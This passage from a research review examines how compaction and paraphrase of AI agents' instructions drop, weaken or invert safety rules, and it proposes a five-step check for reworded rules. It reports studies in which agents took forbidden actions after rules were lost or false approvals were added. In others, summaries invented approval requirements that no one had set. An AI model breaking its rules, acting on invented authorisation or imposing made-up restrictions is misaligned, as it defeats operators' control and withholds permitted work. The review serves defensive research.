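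Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of a constraint also raised retention from 9 to 22 percent with one summarising prompt and from 24 to 38 percent with another. Summarising may therefore be more likely to drop a rule entirely if it sounds optional, although the test did not compare "must" with "should".

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to halve the length of instruction files from 20 real coding agents and "keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim". The model kept 53 percent of the safety rules after one round and 10 percent after five. They cut every output to its length limit before scoring it, so a rule the model copied near the end of an overlong summary would count as lost. This makes the model look worse at keeping rules, though software that enforced the same limit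 would also lose those rules.

They also give an example in which compression reverses the meaning of a warning. LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting the words it scores as least important, removed the "never" from a warning about prescribing to a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The agent could then read the warning as an instruction to prescribe the drug, whereas deleting the whole warning would only have left it uninformed.

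### What happens after a rule is lost?

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how lost rules affect agents' behaviour. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's action, so this part of the result does not depend on an LLM judge. None of the seven models broke a rule while it was in view. After compaction, they did so in 30 percent of sessions, with individual models ranging from 0 to 59 percent. When no rule had ever been given, they took the otherwise banned action in 47 percent of sessions.

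Agents can also start to ignore a rule that nobody has rewritten. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33 percent at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100 percent. Chen ruled out this decay as the reason one model, GLM-5.1, broke a rule. The model never broke the rule in a long uncompacted session where it was visible. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when given a summary that left it out, and stopped breaking it when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

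Three LLM judges voted on whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted sessions. They found that it had in 18, and none of those sessions contained a violation. Of the other 63, 40 percent contained a violation, close to the 37 percent in the inbox experiment. One judge called every rule lost, so a rule counted as surviving only if the other two both found it. The true number of surviving rules may therefore be somewhat higher.

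Compaction increased violations most for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, where they rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data, rose by only 6 points. Models tend to refuse requests that break these norms even without a rule, so the smaller increase need not mean that summaries keep safety norms more often.

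Two features of the test limit how far the rates apply. First, Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries. In a separate comparison, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88 to 23 percent as the limit fell from 300 words to 15. Second, the rules were part of the conversation or the agent's stored notes. When Chen put the same rules in the system message, which the software left out of compaction, violations did not rise. Many operators put their main rules there, so instructions that users give during the conversation are at greater risk.

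All three studies report their main figures only in terms of rules kept or lost, so those figures don't measure how often summaries weaken a rule.

### Exceptions that attach to the wrong thing

*When Less is More* (2026) studies a different kind of compression, in which one model turns a text into a short series of vectors and another reconstructs the text from them. In one example from the paper, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" is reconstructed as "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny." The main words are still there, but the exception now applies to the wrong party. The same error could turn "Nobody may read the logs, except the auditor" into a rule that shuts out only the auditor.

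The researchers measured such errors by asking questions about the reconstructed texts. The questions covered seven topics, including the scope of qualifiers and who did what to whom. The errors barely changed the surface scores. The table shows the results for ordinary web text compressed by three sizes of the Qwen3 model, at the mildest of three compression levels.

| Size of compressor (parameters) | BERTScore | Questions answered correctly |
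|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.997 | 83% |
| 4 billion | 0.996 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 60% |

The largest model had the highest BERTScore and by far the fewest correct answers. The researchers found that larger models tended to restructure a text rather than reproduce it. These models had to restore the exact wording from vectors, which is harder than paraphrasing a text they can see, so the 60 percent figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary paraphrase misplaces an exception. The result extends the earlier findings on minimal edits because nobody planted these errors, and BERTScore still stayed near 1.

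### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

Summaries can add rules as well as lose them. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied the summaries that agents write for themselves during compaction. Each task had a permission ledger, which listed the actions the agent could take, those that were forbidden and those that needed a named person's approval, and a log of any approvals and withdrawals. A statement in a summary counted as unsupported if it contradicted these records.

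One summary included Ben Mehta's approval for renaming a folder, although he had since withdrawn it. Another added a requirement to get approval before publishing release notes, although the ledger allowed the agent to publish them without it. The system had rejected a request to publish to the wrong destination earlier in that session, and the summary turned that rejection into a general requirement.

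Chu had a program flag suspicious sentences, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 checked every summary that contained one. For each of two small open models, the table shows how many of about 1,000 summaries had an unsupported statement that both copies confirmed.

| Model | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

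The real rates are probably higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program had not flagged. Chu also hand-labelled 60 items from another set and found 12 unsupported statements that the two copies had not both confirmed. Even so, additions look much rarer than losses, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the studies of lost rules used different tasks and models.

To test whether the added statements changed behaviour, Chu restored each session to the moment of compaction and reran the rest four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the unsupported sentence. The planned test covered 37 summaries with unsupported restrictions. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentence and in 119 of 148 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new sessions found an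 effect (p = 0.027), but it came mostly from one model and disappeared when Chu left out either of two task types. A further planned check was again inconclusive (p = 0.11).

So the invented restrictions may have had little effect by themselves. In many of these sessions, the agent did not know which destination was allowed, and removing the false sentence did not provide that information. When Chu replaced the sentence with the correct permission, requests for confirmation in the planned test fell to 43 of 148 runs.

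False approvals seem to matter more. Across two sets of replays, agents took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs with the false approval and in 7 of 120 without it. Chu combined these sets only after seeing the results, and in a later set, removing the false approval led to a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. When agents had the full history instead of a summary, they took an unauthorised action in none of the first 120 runs and in 4 of the later 48.

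Many of the invented restrictions in the sessions used to develop the test seem to have come from the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' instructions. Chu replaced it with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was true in these tasks because the rules or the request named every required approval. Where some requirements are unwritten, it could stop an agent from asking when it should.

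## How could a check on reworded safety rules be built and tested?

A check can't detect a change in strength unless it accounts for how the document marks strength. Some documents define their modal verbs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, uses the definitions in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually called RFC 2119.

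| Key word | Synonyms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | REQUIRED, SHALL | An absolute requirement |
| MUST NOT | SHALL NOT | An absolute prohibition |
| SHOULD | RECOMMENDED | There may be valid reasons to ignore it, but only after weighing the full implications |
| SHOULD NOT | NOT RECOMMENDED | The behaviour may be acceptable in particular circumstances, after the same weighing |
| MAY | OPTIONAL | Truly optional |

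These definitions differ from standard deontic logic, in which "must" entails "may". If MAY means optional, it contradicts MUST, so even a forward-only check should reject a change from MUST to MAY. SHOULD is weaker than MUST but includes a duty to think before departing from the rule, which would be lost if "ideally" replaced it.

*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174; Leiba, 2017) clarified that key words such as "MUST" have their defined meanings only in capitals. In lower case they have their ordinary English meanings, and a sentence without any key word can still be binding. Many language models come in "uncased" versions that convert all text to lower case first. A metric built on one of these receives the same input for "MUST" and "must", so it can't detect the change.

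### Strength in published model specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, uses labels to convey much of the strength of its rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October 2026 version with the previous one. Root-level instructions can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden implicitly.

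The new version moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. A check that compared only the sentences under that heading would miss the move. Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus, which answered that the move made no practical difference because of what users could already do, but a reviewer would still want to know about it.

A rule's verb can also be a poor guide to its level. One root-level instruction that Mowshowitz quotes begins "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real", and makes an exception for explicit instructions to the contrary. Bradner defines SHOULD as a recommendation, but the root label places this instruction at the highest level, so a paraphrase that kept "should" and dropped the label could weaken it.

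Other parts of the Spec rely on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences. The boundaries can be checked rule by rule, but the model has to weigh the consequences. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on judgement even more. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action.

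For text like this, a paraphrase has to preserve the considerations, their order of priority, and the limits on the model's discretion. The Spec gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this with the user, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. A paraphrase that told the model to "act on what the user would want on reflection" would keep the topic and the concern for the user, but it would allow the model to refuse to send the email.

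People may also disagree about whether a change matters. OpenAI removed the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" from the new Spec, though traces of them remain. It described such deletions as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. For such passages, a check should probably list the differences and let a person judge whether they matter.

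### A check in five steps

For firm rules, the evidence so far suggests a design that combines several methods:

1. Split both texts into single rules. Keep each rule's heading, level and any definitions with it, and match each original rule with its reworded version.
2. Extract six parts from each version: the bearer (the party it binds), strength, polarity, action, condition and exception.
3. Compare the parts.
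4. Test entailment in both directions on each whole rule.
5. Send a rule to a person if it has no match, if any part differs, or if either direction of entailment fails.

Embedding similarity is useful in the first step because it is good at finding which of 200 rules is about deleting files, even though it is poor at detecting a changed "must". A rule without a match was either dropped or added in the rewording. One original may match two reworded sentences, for example when a paraphrase states an exception separately. The later steps should then treat those two sentences as one rule.

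A program can compare strength and polarity exactly, because each has only a few possible values. The other parts are free text, so a model has to decide whether "user files" and "the user's documents" mean the same thing. An LLM judge could do this with a checklist, rejecting the rewording if any item has changed. Before the fourth step, fragments should be rewritten as full sentences, and commands as statements that the rule is in force.

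The third and fourth steps should catch different errors. On the estimate from Baral's test, scores from NLI metrics and the judge barely changed when the insurer and the insured switched places. Comparing bearers would catch that swap if the extraction was right. Entailment can catch a change that doesn't fit neatly into any of the six parts.

### The file-deletion rule, part by part

The table shows the correct extraction for the rule "The agent must not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion" and its altered versions. The bearer is always the agent. The last column combines the condition and the exception.

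| Version | Strength | Action | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Required | Not deleting | The user has not confirmed |
| "Should not" | Recommended | Not deleting | The user has not confirmed |
| "Is not required to" | Permitted | Not deleting | The user has not confirmed |
| Negation dropped | Required | Deleting | The user has not confirmed |
| Exception dropped | Required | Not deleting | Always |
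| "During business hours" added | Required | Not deleting | In business hours, if the user has not confirmed |
| "Without the user's confirmation, the agent is forbidden to ..." | Required | Not deleting | The user has not confirmed |

Each altered version differs from the original in exactly one cell, while the faithful paraphrase matches it in every cell. The differing cell also shows the reviewer what to look for, which a similarity score can't do.

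The table depends on two conventions. First, "is not required to delete" is recorded as a permission not to delete, as in the deontic square. An extractor that only recorded a "not" would give it the same polarity as "must not delete". Second, "unless the user has confirmed" is recorded as "if the user has not confirmed". Otherwise the check would reject the faithful paraphrase, because the original would have an exception where the paraphrase has a condition.

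### How well can models find who is bound?

*Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) tests something close to the second step. Its dataset, LEXDEMOD, has 7,092 labelled sentences from 23 lease contracts. Each label applies to one party, because the same words can mean different things for each party. For example, "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord.

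The best model, RoBERTa-large, averaged an F1 score of 78 out of 100 across the types, and 58 when it wasn't given the party. Its scores varied considerably between types, as did agreement between the human annotators (measured by Krippendorff's alpha).

| Type | Model's F1 | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 89 | 0.82 |
| Obligation | 86 | 0.82 |
| Entitlement | 82 | 0.68 |
| No obligation | 80 | 0.76 |
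| Prohibition | 67 | 0.44 |
| No entitlement | 64 | 0.41 |

Prohibitions, which matter most in safety rules, were among the hardest for both the model and the people. Sancheti and colleagues suggest this is because the negation can be some distance from the verb, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may". The test set has only 64 prohibitions, so the score for prohibitions is less certain than the one for obligations.

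A paraphrase check has to extract the parts twice, once from the original and once from the paraphrase. RoBERTa-large found exactly the right types for 77 percent of sentences. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get at least one wrong in 1 − 0.77², or about 41 percent, of pairs, and many of these errors would cause false rejections. A current LLM would probably do much better than RoBERTa-large, which dates from 2019, but a developer would have to measure this on the kind of policy being checked. When Sancheti and colleagues moved their model from leases to employment contracts, its F1 fell from 78 to 48. Replacing the parties' names with random placeholders in training raised it to 65.

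LEXDEMOD also leaves out sentences that name no party. Policies contain many of these, such as "User files must not be deleted". If a paraphrase uses this form, the extractor has to infer the bearer from the context or report that it is missing.

### Comparing rules once they are formal

If the extraction is right, software can compare some rules with certainty. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard language for stating what people may do with data and other digital assets. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) gives a method for deciding whether two ODRL rules cover the same events.

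An ODRL rule is a set of constraints, each with an attribute, an operator and a value. In a simplified notation, the file-deletion rule is a prohibition with these constraints:

Action = delete, Asset = user file, Confirmed = no

The version for business hours adds Hour ≥ 9 and Hour < 17. The method first rewrites numerical constraints using only =, < and >. It then turns each rule into a list of alternatives, and cuts every range at each value that appears in either rule. The original applies at any hour, so it becomes five simple rules:

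- before 9
- at exactly 9
- between 9 and 17
- at exactly 17
- after 17

The altered version becomes only two simple rules, one for exactly 9 and one for between 9 and 17. Both are on the original's list, so the original covers everything the altered version does, but not the reverse. The three other rules on the original's list show exactly when the protection lapses.

Salas and colleagues prove that splitting a policy into simple rules preserves the meaning of its permissions and prohibitions, but they report no experiments. The number of simple rules can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Splitting does not work the same way for obligations, because it creates extra duties. For example, if one policy requires paying at least 10 euros and the policy it is compared with mentions the value 20, the single duty becomes three: to pay between 10 and 20 euros, exactly 20, and more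 than 20.

A more serious problem for AI rules is that the method can remove prohibitions altogether, because it treats everything that isn't permitted as forbidden. "The agent may read files and must not delete them" then becomes equivalent to "The agent may read files". A language model given only the second sentence might well delete a file if a user asked. A check that followed ODRL here would approve a rewording that dropped an explicit prohibition, so a check for AI rules should compare permissions and prohibitions separately.

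The method also treats different names as different things, so "user files" and "customer files" would never match. A person or model must first translate both versions into the same vocabulary.

### Translating rules into temporal logic

Researchers have tested that kind of translation with linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how states of a system may follow one another. The operator G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". If "confirmed" means that the user has confirmed the deletion in question, the file-deletion rule becomes

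G(delete → confirmed)

so that the agent never deletes a file without confirmation. Reversing the arrow gives G(confirmed → delete). This formula would make the agent delete every file that the user has confirmed, and would allow it to delete the others too.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six LLMs translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. About three quarters of the 450 formulas were correct. The models did worst on two short requirements about permissions.

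One rule allows a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17 percent of the formulas for it were correct, and four of the six models failed on every attempt. A typical formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did. Such formulas expressed only the literal permission, whereas Newcomb and Ochoa took the rule to forbid the override in the excepted cases, as most readers would. The file-deletion rule is ambiguous in the same way about confirmed deletions.

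Under the other requirement, only the user who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. For this requirement, 27 percent of the formulas were correct, and many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Across all the requirements, the most common error was leaving out part of the text (32 cases). A dropped condition in a paraphrase is the same kind of error, so a translation step could introduce the fault it is meant to find.

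The comparison must also test whether formulas are logically equivalent, not whether their symbols match. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same requirement as different, equivalent formulas.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) describe a larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They turned 897 randomly generated formulas and 578 equivalent rewritings of them into English with fixed templates, then had three LLMs paraphrase the results. Other models translated the English back into LTL, and software checked whether each new formula was equivalent to the original. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced an equivalent formula 69 percent of the time when given examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and many were far more complex than an ordinary rule. But Claude's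 accuracy was only 48 percent on instructions for a robot, where it also had to work out what the words referred to.

The translations also helped expose bad paraphrases. When none of the models recovered the original formula, a person reviewed the paraphrase and rewrote it if necessary. The reviewers rewrote 29.3 percent of the paraphrases, although the prompt had told the LLMs not to add or remove conditions. Some of the rewritten paraphrases may have been unclear rather than wrong. The procedure is close to the fifth step of the design because a failed match sent the text to a person.

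Bayat and colleagues also use fixed templates to turn a model's formula back into English, and the user has to approve the result. A reviewer of safety rules could similarly compare two template sentences. "Always, if the agent deletes a file, the user has confirmed" and "Always, if the user has confirmed, the agent deletes the file" are easier to tell apart than two fluent paraphrases.

### When extraction repeats the original mistake

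If an extractor makes different errors on the two versions of a rule, the parts won't match and a person will review it. If it makes the same error on both, the parts will match and the check will approve the change.

This can happen because the categories are too coarse. LEXDEMOD has no category for recommendations. The simple program that Sancheti and colleagues used for comparison lists both "must" and "should" as signs of obligation. An extractor built this way would label both "must encrypt" and "should encrypt" as obligations.

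Using one model both to reword the rules and to extract their parts creates a similar risk. A model that rewrites "must" as "should" because it treats them as equivalent will probably extract the same strength from both. A different model is safer, though it may make the same mistake. The best safeguard might be for a person to fill in the six parts of the original once, since the original rarely changes and every later paraphrase could be checked against the same entries.

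An extractor may also miss part of a rule completely, and the check can't compare what it hasn't extracted. Hou and Yang (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Control Under Compression*, which tests ways of shortening an agent's instructions. Their "obligation-aware" method lists the obligations in the text and gives each a weight w_i for the risk of losing it. It then tries to maximise

Σ w_i z_i

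within a length limit, where z_i is 1 if it keeps obligation i and 0 if it doesn't. If one obligation depends on another, it must keep both. A model then rewrites the selected obligations. The method also warns the developer when the mandatory ones do not all fit.

Hou and Yang compared this with having a model rewrite the whole text and with copying the most important sections. Three Qwen models then attempted 225 tasks under nine sets of instructions. They completed 93.8 percent with the full instructions. The table shows the percentages for the shortened ones.

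| Length kept | Model rewrites everything | Whole sections copied | Obligation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.7 | 92.4 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 37.8 | 67.9 | 49.5 |
| 35% | 19.9 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| 25% | 16.7 | 20.4 | 21.2 |

At 75 percent of the original length, every mandatory obligation on the extracted lists fit, but the obligation-aware method did much worse than the others. Either the lists were incomplete or the models couldn't follow the new wording. At 35 percent, the obligation-aware method beat general rewriting by 19 points, but the results varied so much across the nine sets of instructions that the true average difference could be anywhere from about zero to 41 points.

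Copying whole sections did best at 50 and 35 percent. This suggests that when a summary has room for the safety rules, software can copy them word for word, so that the model rewords only the rest.

### Planted edits and faithful paraphrases together

To test the finished check, a developer needs altered rules that it should reject and faithful ones that it should accept. Both kinds should include light and heavy rewording, because the amount of rewording that causes errors differs between similarity scores and LLM judges.

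| | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule | The agent must not erase user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | Without the user's confirmation, the agent is forbidden to delete user files. |
| Weaker rule | The agent should not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | Without the user's confirmation, the agent is advised not to delete user files. |

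Baral proposes LEXFLIP as a third check alongside identical and unrelated pairs, but it covers only the bottom left cell. The bottom right cell is probably closest to what a careless rewriter produces. An easy way to fill it is to write a faithful paraphrase and then plant one edit in it.

The edits should cover all six parts and include changes that strengthen rules and changes that weaken them. Some should change only a sentence's level or heading, not its wording. Several people should label every pair without knowing which edits the developer planted, since a supposedly faithful paraphrase may contain an accidental change. The final test should use rules that were not used to develop the check, preferably by a different writer, because Frias's adjusted drift guard did much better than chance only on familiar material.

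Results for each part matter more than the average, because a check could catch every dropped negation and miss every change of bearer. Small samples give imprecise estimates, though. If a check catches 93 of 100 planted edits, its true rate could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent. If it catches all 20 edits to one part, it could still miss up to 14 percent of such edits.

### What the error rates mean for a whole policy

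Suppose a rewording changes the meaning of 10 of a policy's 200 rules, and the check catches 93 percent of the altered rules but wrongly rejects 20 percent of the faithful ones. These rates are illustrative, since no study has measured both for rules.

The check would flag about 9 of the 10 altered rules and 38 of the 190 faithful ones. A person would have to read 47 pairs instead of 200, and about one in five would contain a real change. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one altered rule passes is

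1 − 0.93^10 = 0.52

so a check that sounds accurate would approve a faulty policy about half the time. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, it would have to catch about 99.5 percent of altered rules.

A second check could achieve this in theory. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first, that the two checks' errors are independent, and that a person reads any rule either check flags.

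| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Altered rules flagged, out of 10 | 9.3 | 9.95 |
| Faithful rules flagged, out of 190 | 38 | 68 |
| Chance that at least one altered rule passes | 52% | 5% |

Two real checks are unlikely to be this independent, because they tend to fail on the same difficult sentences. Misses within one policy may also be related. If the rewriter changed "must" to "should" in all 10 rules, the check might catch either all of them or none. In that extreme case, the chance of missing at least one rule would be 7 percent instead of 52 percent, but any miss would let all 10 weakened rules through.

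### Testing the agent instead of the text

A developer could also run an agent on the same tasks under both wordings instead of comparing the texts. Hou and Yang did this with shortened instructions, and a program checked the final state of each simulated environment, so no judge had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Most failures involved faulty tool use, and most of the rest were replies the software could not read. Their success rates therefore measure whether an agent could still do its work, not how often it broke a policy. A test of safety rules would have to count violations separately.

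Each approach misses changes that the other can catch.

| Change | Comparing the texts | Testing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Must not" becomes "should not" | Catches it if the check distinguishes the two strengths | Misses it unless the agent has a reason to delete |
| The prohibition lapses at night | Catches it if the check extracts the condition | Misses it unless a task takes place at night |
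| A rule disappears, but the agent would behave that way anyway | Catches it | Misses it |
| The new wording is faithful, but the agent follows it less reliably | Misses it | Catches it if the tasks involve that rule |

The first row follows from Bradner's definition. SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for good reasons, so an agent may treat it just like MUST NOT until somebody offers one. A useful task would have a user explain that the disk is nearly full and the files look old. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in difficult cases.

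Behavioural tests also need many runs. If an agent breaks a weakened rule in 5 percent of runs, a test of 20 runs has a 36 percent chance of showing no violation, and a developer would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The results apply only to the model tested, so the developer would have to repeat the runs after changing models, even though the meaning of the two texts would stay the same.

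Comparing the texts can suggest which tasks to run. For the business-hours version, the leftover simple rules cover times before 9:00, exactly 17:00 and after 17:00. An unconfirmed request to delete a file at 20:00 would therefore test the difference directly, whereas requests at noon would not test it, however many were run.
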